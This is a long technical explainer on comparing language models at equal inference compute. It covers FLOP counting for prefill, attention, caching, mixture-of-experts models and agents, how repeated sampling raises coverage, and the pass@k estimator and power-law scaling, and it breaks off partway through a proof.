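# Comparing language models at equal inference compute: answer quality as a function of total FLOPs across model sizes

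## What an equal-cost comparison of two language models is

An equal-cost comparison of two language models gives each the same amount of computation to use on a problem and compares the quality of their answers. A model with 8 billion parameters can write about nine answers with the computation that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. The comparison tests whether it is better to take the large model's one answer or the best of the small model's nine. A ranking based on one attempt per model cannot settle this, because it doesn't account for the computation each attempt uses. *The Larger the Better?* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2024) made almost the same comparison for models that write computer code, setting one output from a 70-billion-parameter model against five from a 13-billion-parameter model.

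### How a model spends computation

A language model is a program that repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model multiplies nearly every parameter by another number and adds up the products. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about two FLOPs per parameter per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. FLOPs here means a number of operations, not operations per second.

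By this rule, the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion FLOPs per token and the 70-billion-parameter model about 140 billion. Dividing the larger figure by the smaller gives the pair's cost ratio *r*, which is 8.75, hence "about nine". The estimate assumes that both models write answers of the same length. It also ignores the prompt and the extra computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones, both of which an exact count must include.

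Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing component picks a few blocks of parameters ("experts") for each token, so the computation per token depends on these active parameters rather than the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters and the smaller has 284 billion, a ratio of 5.6, but they activate 49 billion and 13 billion per token, so *r* is only about 3.8.

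Running a trained model, or inference, has two phases. First, in prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, and it can process the tokens in parallel. Then, in decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, with one pass through the model per token, because each token depends on the one before. The model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values") and rereads them for every new token instead of recomputing them. Several answers to one prompt can share a single prefill. The two phases can also use different amounts of compute per token. For example, the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) activates 8 billion parameters during prefill and 16 billion during decoding.

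### One right answer among nine

Nine answers are more useful than one only if they differ. At each step, a language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one using a setting called the temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so nine runs give nearly identical answers. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often. Repeated sampling means drawing *k* independent answers to the same prompt at a temperature above zero; Hassid and colleagues used 0.6 to 0.8.

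Suppose the small model solves some problem in 10% of its attempts and the large model in 50%. The chance that at least one of nine independent attempts by the small model succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, which is higher than the large model's 50% chance in one attempt. If the small model succeeds in only 5% of attempts, its chance over nine attempts falls to 37%, and the large model is the better choice. Coverage is the fraction of problems in a test set for which at least one of *k* samples is correct. Papers on code generation call it pass@k. The miss rate is one minus the coverage.

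Coverage benefits a user only if the correct answer can be picked out from the wrong ones. In the example with a 10% success rate, nine attempts contain 0.9 correct answers on average, and a user who doesn't already know the solution has to find it among about eight wrong ones. This requires a verifier, which is anything that judges a candidate answer. A proof checker can determine conclusively whether a formal mathematical proof is correct. Unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known outputs, are almost as conclusive for code. For most other questions, the best available verifier may be a reward model, a neural network trained to score answers, and its scores are only estimates.

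Selection accuracy is the fraction of problems for which the one answer finally returned is correct. It equals coverage if the verifier is perfect and otherwise falls below it, sometimes far below. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 samples per problem from an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Coverage reached 98%, while selection accuracy stayed near 41% with the usual ways of picking an answer without an answer key. A comparison based on coverage therefore measures whether a model could have produced the solution, which is the wrong measure for many uses.

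### The problem stated formally

Write *N* for the size of the model, *k* for the number of samples, *T* for the number of tokens in each answer and *C* for the budget in FLOPs. Let *Q* be the chosen measure of quality and *F* the total inference FLOPs. The task is then to choose *N*, *k* and *T* so as to

maximise *Q*(*N*, *k*, *T*) subject to *F*(*N*, *k*, *T*) ≤ *C*.

An equal-FLOP comparison fixes the budget *C* and gives each model the number of samples that uses it up. With the simplest count, *F* = 2*NkT*, that number is *k* = *C* / (2*NT*), so a model half the size gets twice as many samples. Because *k* must be a whole number, Hassid and colleagues round it down. Applied strictly, that rule gives the 8-billion-parameter model in the opening example eight attempts, not nine.

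Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, look for the model size, number of generated tokens and inference strategy that minimise the error rate. The strategy covers both generating candidate answers and choosing among them. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, look for the model, and either the number of attempts or their maximum length, that maximise accuracy. The formula doesn't specify whether *C* limits the compute for each question or only the average, and they apply the same cap to every question. A cap on the average would allow compute saved on easy questions to be used on hard ones, which could favour a different model.

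An equal-compute comparison also has to account for answer length, because many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. The same budget can go to one long attempt or several short ones, and neither is always better. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares eight short attempts with one long reasoning attempt, using two variants of the same 30-billion-parameter model on three sets of programming problems. The two options scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other on the first set. The long attempt was 1.3 points better on the second, and the short attempts were 1.3 points better on the third. These gaps are small, and the two options did not use exactly equal resources. The short attempts took less than half the time on the first set, while the long attempt was faster on the second.

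The model size *N* can't be chosen freely, because a developer releases perhaps two to eight sizes. Models from different developers also differ in training data and later tuning, so comparing across families doesn't isolate the effect of size, though it is still a sensible way to decide which model to run. The cleanest experiments stay within one family, such as the four sizes of Code Llama (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters) that Hassid and colleagues used.

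### The plot

Graphs usually show the solution with total inference FLOPs on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal ratios of compute. Each model has one curve, which begins at the FLOPs needed for a single answer, because the model cannot answer with fewer, and rises to the right as the number of samples grows. In the opening example, the large model's curve begins at almost ten times as many FLOPs as the small model's.

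Most papers also plot quality against the number of samples, and on that graph the larger model's curve is usually higher. On a logarithmic axis, converting samples to total FLOPs shifts each curve to the right by a fixed distance, because each sample from a given model costs about the same number of FLOPs (leaving aside the shared prompt). The larger model's curve shifts further than the smaller model's, by the logarithm of *r*. The larger model is better at a given compute budget if its curve is still higher there after the shift.

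At each budget, the highest curve shows the best quality any of the models can reach. These highest points form the upper envelope, and a crossover budget is one at which the envelope passes from one model's curve to another's. Two curves may cross once, several times or never. Wu and colleagues drew this graph for Pythia, a family of openly available models, on grade-school arithmetic problems, plotting error instead of accuracy. Each model's error falls as the budget grows and then levels off. The smaller models have lower error at first, and larger ones do better once the smaller ones have levelled off.

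A related graph plots each model as a single point instead of a curve. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) ran 19 open models once per question and plotted each model's accuracy against its average FLOPs per question. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures. This method is convenient for surveying many models, but it does not show how much a model would gain from more attempts at each question.

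### What the training laws leave out

The optimisation problem above has the same form as an older one about training. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training computation. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 when data and computation are not limiting. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β. Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. They minimised *L* for a fixed training budget and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion.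 For a tenfold budget, Kaplan and colleagues had advised a model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same computation, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

The rule picks the model with the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, ignoring the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that the compute used by repeated sampling grows with both model size and the number of samples, which favours smaller models trained for longer. Developers already depart widely from the rule. Llama 3-70B, for example, was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, according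 to the table in Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*. Loss is also an imperfect measure of what a user wants. Two models with similar losses can differ in how often they solve a given problem, and the gain from repeated sampling depends steeply on that success rate, as the jump from 37% to 61% in the example above illustrates.

### Choices that can reverse the verdict

Whether a small model beats a large one at equal cost depends on how cost is measured, and parameter count is a poor measure. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models tuned to follow instructions with models trained to imitate long worked-out reasoning. The reasoning models look better at equal size, but the ranking reverses on most of the tests at equal FLOPs, because a larger model that answers briefly can use fewer FLOPs than a smaller one that writes at length.

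FLOPs are only one measure of cost. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives figures for two models with the same score on the firm's index of general ability. Inkling 2 Mini used about 2.8 times less computation than Qwen3.8 27B, estimated roughly as active parameters multiplied by tokens. It was also about four times faster per task and six times cheaper. All three measures favour Inkling 2 Mini, but the ranking of two models closer in cost could easily depend on the measure used. Sadhukhan and colleagues found such a reversal when they included the cost of rereading the KV cache, which removed much of the apparent advantage of small models.

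The definition of success matters at least as much. Hassid and colleagues found that small models often did better when unit tests could identify a working program. Without tests, ranking the small model's outputs and choosing the best did worse than taking a single answer from a larger model. I expect most disagreements between headline claims to come from different definitions of success, since coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) is easy to measure and favors whichever model gets more attempts.

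Which model does better can depend on the tasks, even when compute and the measure of success stay fixed. Brown and colleagues compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 at equal FLOPs. The small model had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, but the large one was almost always better on competitive programming. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller of DeepSeek's two models achieves comparable results on reasoning tasks when it can generate more tokens, but it trails on tests of knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks. A plausible reason is that extra tokens help a model work through a derivation but cannot supply a fact that is not stored in its parameters.

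Which model does better can also depend on the budget. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues found a 7-billion-parameter model ahead of a 34-billion one until the small model had drawn about 128 samples. A researcher who stopped at 50 samples would have recommended the small model without qualification. They add that real deployments usually use much less compute than the crossover budget, which was a fair reading of practice in 2024, but budgets have grown since. Inkling 2 Mini generates about 152,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' index. Generation alone takes roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, more than ten times the largest of the three budgets that Wu and colleagues marked on their Pythia graph. The tasks are also far harder than grade-school arithmetic, and harder tasks move the crossover too, so the larger budget alone doesn't establish which side of the crossover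 a current model is on.

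## Counting the FLOPs of reading a prompt and writing answers

The estimate of nine small-model answers for one large-model answer leaves out the compute used to read the prompt and to relate each token to earlier ones (attention). With both included, the number for Llama 3 8B and 70B can be about 7, 16 or 77, depending on the prompt's length, whether the model reads it once for all samples, and how much earlier text the models attend to.

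### The cost of one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of *L* layers. The model represents each token as a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width, and passes it through the layers in turn. The computation has two parts.

One part uses the parameters and costs the familiar 2*N* FLOPs per token.

The other part is attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens. In every layer, each earlier token has left a key and a value in the KV cache, and both are lists of numbers. The layer computes a third list, the query, from the new token. It multiplies the query with each of the *c* keys to get *c* relevance scores, which takes about 2*dc* FLOPs. It then adds up the *c* values, weighted by those scores, which takes another 2*dc*. None of these multiplications involves a parameter, so the 2*N* term doesn't cover them. Over all layers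 they come to 4*Ldc*, and the cost of one token is

*f*(*c*) ≈ 2*N* + 4*Ldc* = 2(*N* + 2*Ldc*),

where *c*, the context length, is the number of tokens up to that point. Brown and colleagues use this formula for their Llama 3 curves. It omits some small items, such as the softmax that turns the scores into weights. By the count in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the softmax adds about 1% to the attention term in a model with Llama 3's head size.

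Many models, including Llama 3, share one set of keys and values among several query heads. This shrinks the KV cache, but the model still compares every query with every key, so the attention term in the FLOP count stays the same.

The value of *N* depends on whether it includes the table that turns each incoming token into its list of numbers. The model only looks up a row in this table, which involves no multiplication, so *LEAP-LLM* (2026) leaves the lookup out. *Scale or Reason?* follows Hoffmann and colleagues and counts it as a full matrix multiplication. The table holds about 0.5 billion of the 8.03 billion parameters in Llama 3 8B, and about 1.1 billion of the 70.6 billion in the 70B model. The ratio *r* is 8.8 with the table included and 9.3 without it. The examples below use 8.8 because Brown and colleagues also use the full parameter count.

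### From one token to *k* answers

Let the prompt have *P* tokens and each answer *T* tokens. Brown and colleagues count the prefill once and the decoding once per sample:

*F*(*k*) = [*f*(1) + … + *f*(*P*)] + *k* [*f*(*P* + 1) + … + *f*(*P* + *T*)].

Working out the sums gives

*F*(*k*) ≈ 2*N*(*P* + *kT*) + 2*Ld*(*P*² + *k*(2*PT* + *T*²)).

The first term grows with the number of tokens the model processes, and the second with the number of pairs of tokens it compares. An exact count is one token lower, because the last answer token is never fed back into the model. *KEEP-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for compressing long prompts, therefore counts *P* + *T* − 1 positions. The difference is negligible for answers of ordinary length.

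One prefill can serve all *k* samples because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The prompt's keys and values are therefore the same for every answer, so the server computes them once and starts each answer from the same cache. The 2*PT* term still applies to every sample, because each answer token attends to the cached keys and values of every prompt token.

*AVIS* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) derives the same structure for models that answer questions about images, where the image processing and the prefill each happen once. It also checks that decoding compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. Nine samples per question contained 8.72 times as many tokens as one sample (1,352,350 against 155,038 over the whole test set).

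Whether samples can share a prefill depends on the system and the prompts. Sending *k* separate requests to a commercial service without prompt caching requires *k* prefills. Samples that run on different machines need at least one prefill per machine, and a server short of memory may discard the cache between samples. The prompts may also differ. Brown and colleagues suggest varying them to get more diverse answers, as the programming system AlphaCode did by giving its samples different tags. Two prompts can share computation only for the text before their first difference, so a tag at the end adds almost no computation, while a tag at the beginning prevents sharing.

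Published formulas differ on this point too. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) counts a full prefill for every independent answer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) does the same, multiplying the total compute for an answer, including prefill, by the number of answers. Either count can be right if it matches what the system did.

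### The equal-cost rule

The attention term is small for short texts: at 1,000 tokens of context, it adds about 3% to the FLOPs per token in Llama 3 8B. Leaving it out gives a simple rule for how many small-model samples use the same FLOPs as a given number of large-model samples.

Let the small model have *n* parameters and the large one *N*, so that *r* = *N*/*n*, and let the large model draw *S* samples. With shared prefill, the costs are equal when

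2*n*(*P* + *kT*) = 2*N*(*P* + *ST*).

Dividing both sides by 2*nT*, and writing *q* for the prompt ratio *P*/*T*, gives *q* + *k* = *r*(*q* + *S*), or

*k* = *rS* + *q*(*r* − 1).

If the large model answers once, this becomes *k* = *r* + *q*(*r* − 1). The first term is the number of answers the small model can generate with the compute the large model uses to generate one. The second is the number of additional answers it can generate with the compute it saves on the prompt, because reading the prompt takes it only 1/*r* of the large model's FLOPs.

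If each model rereads the prompt for every sample, *P* + *T* is a factor on both sides of the equation and cancels, so *k* = *rS* regardless of prompt length. For a single large-model answer (*S* = 1), *k* = *r*.

With a 500-token prompt and 500-token answers, Llama 3 70B needs about 1.41 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to read the prompt and write one answer. The 8B model needs 8.0 × 10¹² FLOPs to read the prompt and the same amount to write each answer, so if it reads the prompt only once, it can write 16.6 answers for the 70B model's total. With a 5,000-token prompt and 500-token answers, the rule gives about 87 answers. If the 8B model rereads the prompt for each answer, it can write 8.8 answers in both cases.

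These differences are large enough to change which model does better. In the earlier example, the small model had a 5% success rate, and nine attempts left it short of the large model's 50%. Sixteen attempts give it a 56% chance of at least one success, so it outperforms the large model if a verifier can find the correct answer.

Partial sharing gives an intermediate number of answers. If a server can draw only four answers from each prefill, the small model can write 26 answers to the 5,000-token prompt, because it has to read the prompt seven times.

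*AgentTTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent conversion, expressing every budget as a number of answers from a 3-billion-parameter model that reads 128 tokens and writes 64. On that task *q* is 2, and one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 68 answers from the 3-billion one, although the larger model has only 23 times as many parameters. The formula also covers other prompt and answer lengths, because *AgentTTS* divides one budget among the steps of a larger job, such as finding documents and then answering from them.

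The small model's advantage from the prompt fades when the large model also samples many times. Dividing the rule by *S* gives *r* + *q*(*r* − 1)/*S* small-model samples for each large-model sample. The second term shrinks as *S* grows because the large model also spreads the compute for its single prefill over more answers.

| Samples from the 70B model | 8B samples per 70B sample, prompt as long as the answer | Prompt ten times as long as the answer | Every sample rereads the prompt |
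|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6 | 86.6 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

On a graph of quality against FLOPs, prefill therefore matters mainly at the left end, where the large model has drawn only a few samples. The curves of Brown and colleagues run to 10,000 samples, so most of their range is unaffected. The left end is still important because most people draw a single answer from a large model. On their mathematics and programming tasks, Brown and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt (five for formal proofs, for instance) and capped the answers at 200 tokens for proofs, 512 for the other mathematics problems and 1,024 for programs. The prompts for the proofs were probably several times as long as the answers.

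The rule also assumes that both models write answers of the same length, which is often wrong for models that reason at length. If the large model writes *T*₁ tokens per answer and the small one *T*₂, the number of samples becomes

*k* = [*r*(*P* + *ST*₁) − *P*] / *T*₂.

In the 500-token example, a small model that writes 1,000 tokens per answer gets 8.3 samples instead of 16.6. A small model that writes long answers can therefore lose everything it gained from sharing the prompt. Prompt length can also differ, because models from different families split the same text into different tokens.

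### Long contexts

The attention term equals the parameter term when 4*Ldc* = 2*N*, or at a context length of *N*/(2*Ld*). This length is about 31,000 tokens for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and about 54,000 tokens for the 70B model, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

The smaller model gets there first because its layers and width shrink less than its parameter count does. It has about one ninth of the parameters but one fifth of the product *Ld*. Its cost advantage therefore declines as the context grows:

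| Context length (tokens) | FLOPs per token, 8B (billions) | FLOPs per token, 70B (billions) | Cost ratio *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 16 | 141 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 20 | 163 | 8.0 |
| 32,768 | 33 | 227 | 6.8 |
| 131,072 | 85 | 485 | 5.7 |

*r* would approach 5 if the context kept getting longer. The original Llama 3 models accept only 8,192 tokens, but the Llama 3.1 models, which have the same number of layers and the same width, accept about 128,000.

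Including attention in the earlier examples reduces the number of small-model samples from 16.6 to 16.3 with 500 tokens of prompt and 500 of answer. With the 5,000-token prompt, the number falls from 87 to 77, mostly because each of the small model's many answers has to attend to the whole prompt.

A constant number of FLOPs per token is therefore a reasonable approximation only for short texts. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, and Jeddi and colleagues both use it. Jeddi and colleagues prove that the true FLOP count lies between two fixed multiples of the number of tokens, but the gap between those multiples widens as the maximum context length increases. At 31,000 tokens, this approximation omits half the FLOPs per token in the 8B model.

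Papers also differ by a factor of two in how many FLOPs they count for attention in the prompt. A prompt token attends only to earlier tokens, so a prompt of *P* tokens involves about *P*²/2 pairs. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, halves the attention FLOPs for this reason, and Besta and colleagues do the same. *LEAP-LLM* and Jeddi and colleagues count all *P*² pairs. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the disagreement began in the training literature, where Kaplan and colleagues used the lower figure and Hoffmann and colleagues the higher. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) suggests that the higher figure comes from overlooking that tokens attend only to earlier ones. The lower figure is the better choice for current systems, since efficient software skips the half of the pairs that the model never uses. For Llama 3 8B,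 using the higher figure adds about 7% to the FLOPs for reading 5,000 tokens and 35% for 32,768.

Part of the apparent disagreement is only notation. The per-token formula above has the term 4*Ldc*, where *c* is the position of the current token, while other papers write 2*LdP*, where *P* is the length of the whole text. The two terms agree on average because the mean position in a text of *P* tokens is about *P*/2.

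The 2*N* rule underestimates the compute of very small models even at moderate sequence lengths. *Distillation Scaling Laws* compares 2*N*, with *N* excluding the embedding table, against a full count for 33 models at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens. The rule was 40% too low for the smallest model, with 103 million parameters, and 7% too low for the largest, with 12.6 billion. The error is larger for small models because attention and the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, make up a larger share of their compute. The largest model uses 123 times as many FLOPs per token as the smallest by the 2*N* rule, but only 80 times as many by the full count. A study that used the rule to match compute between these two models would therefore give the smallest about 50% more samples than equal compute allows.

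Some models save computation by using a sliding window, where a layer attends only to the most recent *w* tokens. The attention FLOPs per token stop growing once the text is longer than *w*. *KEEP-Bench* gives the number of token pairs for a text of *T* tokens as *wT* − *w*(*w* − 1)/2. For 32,768 tokens and a window of 4,096, that is 23% of the pairs in full attention. Models often use windows in some layers and full attention in others, so the pairs have to be counted separately for each layer.

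### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter term is two FLOPs per active parameter. *Share More, Search Less* instead counts from the architecture. It multiplies the width of one expert's hidden layer by the number of experts active per token, then counts the FLOPs of an ordinary layer with that hidden width.

Using total parameters instead of active ones can distort a comparison badly. With the two DeepSeek-V4 models and a prompt as long as the answer, the smaller model gets 6 samples for each answer from the larger under the rule if *r* is based on active parameters (*r* = 3.8), and 10 if it is based on total parameters (*r* = 5.6).

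Calculating FLOPs for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash requires two parameter counts, 8 billion for prefill and 16 billion for decoding. If the prompt is ten times as long as the answer and we ignore attention, the compute for one answer from the larger DeepSeek-V4 model is enough for 28 samples from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Using the decoding count for both phases would lower that number to 23.

The experts usually replace only the part of each layer that processes tokens one by one, and attention runs in full for every token. The attention term therefore overtakes the parameter term at a shorter text length than in a dense model of the same shape. A mixture-of-experts model with the layers and width of Llama 3 70B but only 25 billion active parameters would reach that point at about 19,000 tokens instead of 54,000. This makes active parameters a less reliable measure of compute for long texts than for short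 ones.

Counting each parameter once underestimates the FLOPs of looped transformers, because they send each token through some layers more than once and each use of a parameter takes two FLOPs.

### Agents

An agent is a model that works in turns. It writes a command, software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. Each sample was a full agent run, and they drew 250 samples per bug.

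All runs on the same problem start from the same prompt, so they can share its prefill. After the first turn, each run has its own history of commands and outputs, and no other run can reuse the cache for that history.

Within a run, the cost depends on whether the server keeps the cache between turns. Let the agent take *m* turns, write *T* tokens in each, and receive *E* tokens of output after every turn but the last. If the cache survives, the model processes each token once, and the total is

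*P* + *mT* + (*m* − 1)*E* tokens.

If it doesn't, the model has to read the entire history again at each turn, and the total is

*mP* + *mT* + (*T* + *E*)*m*(*m* − 1)/2 tokens.

The second expression grows with the square of the number of turns. With a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and 30 turns, each with 500 tokens written and 1,500 tokens of output afterward, the model processes 60,500 tokens with a surviving cache and 945,000 without one, almost sixteen times as many. With 60 turns, the first figure doubles and the second nearly quadruples, so the lack of a cache increases the token count much more for a small model that needs more turns than a large one.

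Caching affects the comparison between models less than this gap suggests. If both models take the same number of turns and both have a cache, the shared starting prompt makes up only 3% of a run. The rule then gives 9.1 small-model runs for one large-model run, against 8.8 without caching. A shared prompt allows many extra small-model runs when the models give single answers, but almost none here. Attention over long histories lowers the number further. With attention included, the 60,500-token run takes 6.9 times as many FLOPs on a model shaped like Llama 3 70B as on one shaped like the 8B, so one large-model run equals about seven small-model runs.

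Caching affects the comparison far more when only one of the two models has it. In this example, it would give the cached model about a sixteenfold advantage in FLOPs, excluding attention, which is enough to outweigh the whole difference in parameters. Agents that shorten or summarise their history also complicate the count, because the server has to recompute the cache from the first altered token onwards.

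Some systems combine several models. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) studies a pair in which one model sends information to another, and records how many tokens each model reads and writes for each problem. The compute is then two FLOPs per parameter per token, calculated separately for each model. A text message between them counts twice because one model writes it and the other reads it.

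A single token total is more ambiguous. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) multiplies twice the number of parameters by all tokens processed, both prompt and generated. For the 30-turn run above, "all tokens" could mean 60,500 or 945,000, depending on whether it includes repeated readings.

### What a study must report

A reader can recompute the cost of an experiment only with the following information:

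- the active parameters of each model, with separate figures for prefill and decoding where they differ, and a note on whether they include the embedding table;
- the number of layers, the width and the type of attention;
- the measured numbers of prompt and answer tokens for each model, in that model's own tokens, and the share of answers that ran into the length limit;
- how often the system ran prefill, and what it kept in the cache between samples and between turns;
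- every other call to a model, including failed attempts and the calls that choose the final answer;
- the counting rules, in particular whether a multiplication and an addition count as one operation or two, and whether the prompt's attention cost is halved.

Answer lengths have to be measured because they can vary widely around the average. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, drew 80 answers per problem from the open model gpt-oss-20b on 186 competition problems in mathematics. At the highest reasoning setting, 16% of the answers reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, while none did at the lowest. Equal numbers of samples at the two settings therefore use very different amounts of computation. Hariri and colleagues also want the total to include warm-up runs, discarded tokens and the verifier's computation, which can be substantial.

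Averaging prompt lengths before computing FLOPs is another common source of error. Attention FLOPs grow with the square of the length, so *KEEP-Bench* computes FLOPs for each case and then averages them. For two prompts of 1,000 and 9,000 tokens, using the mean length of 5,000 gives an attention FLOP count 39% below the true average. When many cases share text, *KEEP-Bench* counts the prefill FLOPs for that text once and divides them among the cases. This is reasonable if the system keeps the cache, but the FLOPs per case then depend on how many cases the test contains.

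Figures from different papers may not be comparable even when both are labelled "FLOPs". *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts one operation per parameter where most papers count two. That halves the parameter term, and the paper's attention term is a quarter of the one given above. The halving cancels out when the paper compares its own models on short texts, but plotting its results alongside those of Brown and colleagues would show them at half their true FLOPs or less. Levi expands FLOPS as floating-point operations per second, although the formula that follows gives a number of operations. The error doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it could mislead a reader who divides by a chip's speed to get a running time.

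Researchers usually can't calculate FLOPs for proprietary models, because developers seldom publish parameter counts. *KEEP-Bench* leaves such models out of its FLOP estimates. To include them, researchers have to guess the number of active parameters, and a twofold error in that guess changes *r*, and with it the number of samples, by a factor of two or more.

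## How the chance of at least one correct answer grows with samples

An equal-FLOP graph plots coverage against the FLOP counts above. Coverage rises with the number of samples *k*, but how fast it rises at large *k* depends less on the model's average success rate than on how many problems the model almost never solves.

### Measuring coverage

In this section, *N* is the number of samples a researcher draws for a problem, *C* is the number of correct ones, and the success rate *p* is the chance that a single sample is correct.

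Estimating *p* as *C*/*N* and putting it into the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives a result that is too low on average. With a true success rate of 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65%, but the estimate with *N* = 10 averages 49% over many repeated experiments. This happens because coverage climbs steeply while *p* is small and then flattens, so overestimating *p* raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

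The standard estimator comes from the 2021 work that introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems:

coverage at *k* = 1 − (*N* − *C* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*),

where "*N* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* samples out of *N*. The fraction is the share of picks that contain only wrong answers. Any *k* of the *N* samples amount to a fair trial of *k* attempts, so averaging over every possible pick introduces no bias. With ten samples and one correct answer, half of all sets of five contain the correct one, and the estimate for *k* = 5 is 50%. The shortcut gives 41%. Brown and colleagues apply the formula to each problem and average the results over the benchmark.

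For *N* = 10,000, the two counts can have three thousand digits. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives code that computes their ratio as a product of *C* ordinary numbers, from 1 − *k*/(*N* − *C* + 1) to 1 − *k*/*N*.

The estimator works only up to *k* = *N*, and it gets noisy near that limit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) derives the variance at *k* = 1 and *k* = *N*. For a problem with a 1% success rate and 100 samples, the formulas give a standard deviation of 1 percentage point at *k* = 1 and 48 points at *k* = 100. Averaging over 128 such problems reduces the 48 points to about 4, which can still hide a small difference between models.

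### Exponential for one problem, power law for many

With enough samples, even very weak models reach substantial coverage. Brown and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, on 128 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. It solved 0.27% with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the competitive programming problems of CodeContests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one agent run to 56% with 250 on the software bugs of SWE-bench Lite.

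On a logarithmic axis these gains accumulate gradually over several orders of magnitude, whereas a single problem follows a much more abrupt curve. Its miss rate after *k* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially. At a success rate of 10%, every seven extra samples cut the miss rate roughly in half. If every problem behaves this way, one might expect the benchmark's miss rate to fall exponentially too. Brown and colleagues found instead that coverage often follows

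coverage ≈ exp(−*ak*^−*b*),

with *a* and *b* fitted to each model and benchmark. When coverage is high, this means that the miss rate is close to *ak*^−*b*, a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted *a* = 6.59 and *b* = 0.28 for Pythia-160M on MATH, which gives 61% at 10,000 samples, near the measured 57%.

Schaeffer and colleagues resolve the puzzle by noting that success rates vary across problems. After *k* samples, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with success rates far above 1/*k* and has probably missed those far below it. The miss rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with success rates below 1/*k*. Increasing *k* tenfold lowers that threshold tenfold, and the gain depends on how many problems have success rates between the old threshold and the new one. The chance of missing any given problem falls exponentially with *k*, but at each *k* there are harder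 problems that the model has only begun to solve.

Their theorem makes this exact. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of success rates, which describes how thickly the problems cluster around each value of *p*. The benchmark's miss rate is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over this density:

miss rate = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* *f*(*p*) d*p*.

If *f*(*p*) behaves like *gp*^(*b* − 1) near zero, for positive constants *g* and *b*, then the miss rate approaches *g*Γ(*b*)*k*^−*b* as *k* grows, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Conversely, if the miss rate approaches *Ak*^−*b*, then *f*(*p*) must behave like (*A*/Γ(*b*))*p*^(*b* − 1) near zero.

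The proof of the first direction has three steps:

1. For large *k*, problems with *p* many times larger than 1/*k* contribute almost nothing to the integral, so only the density near zero matters.
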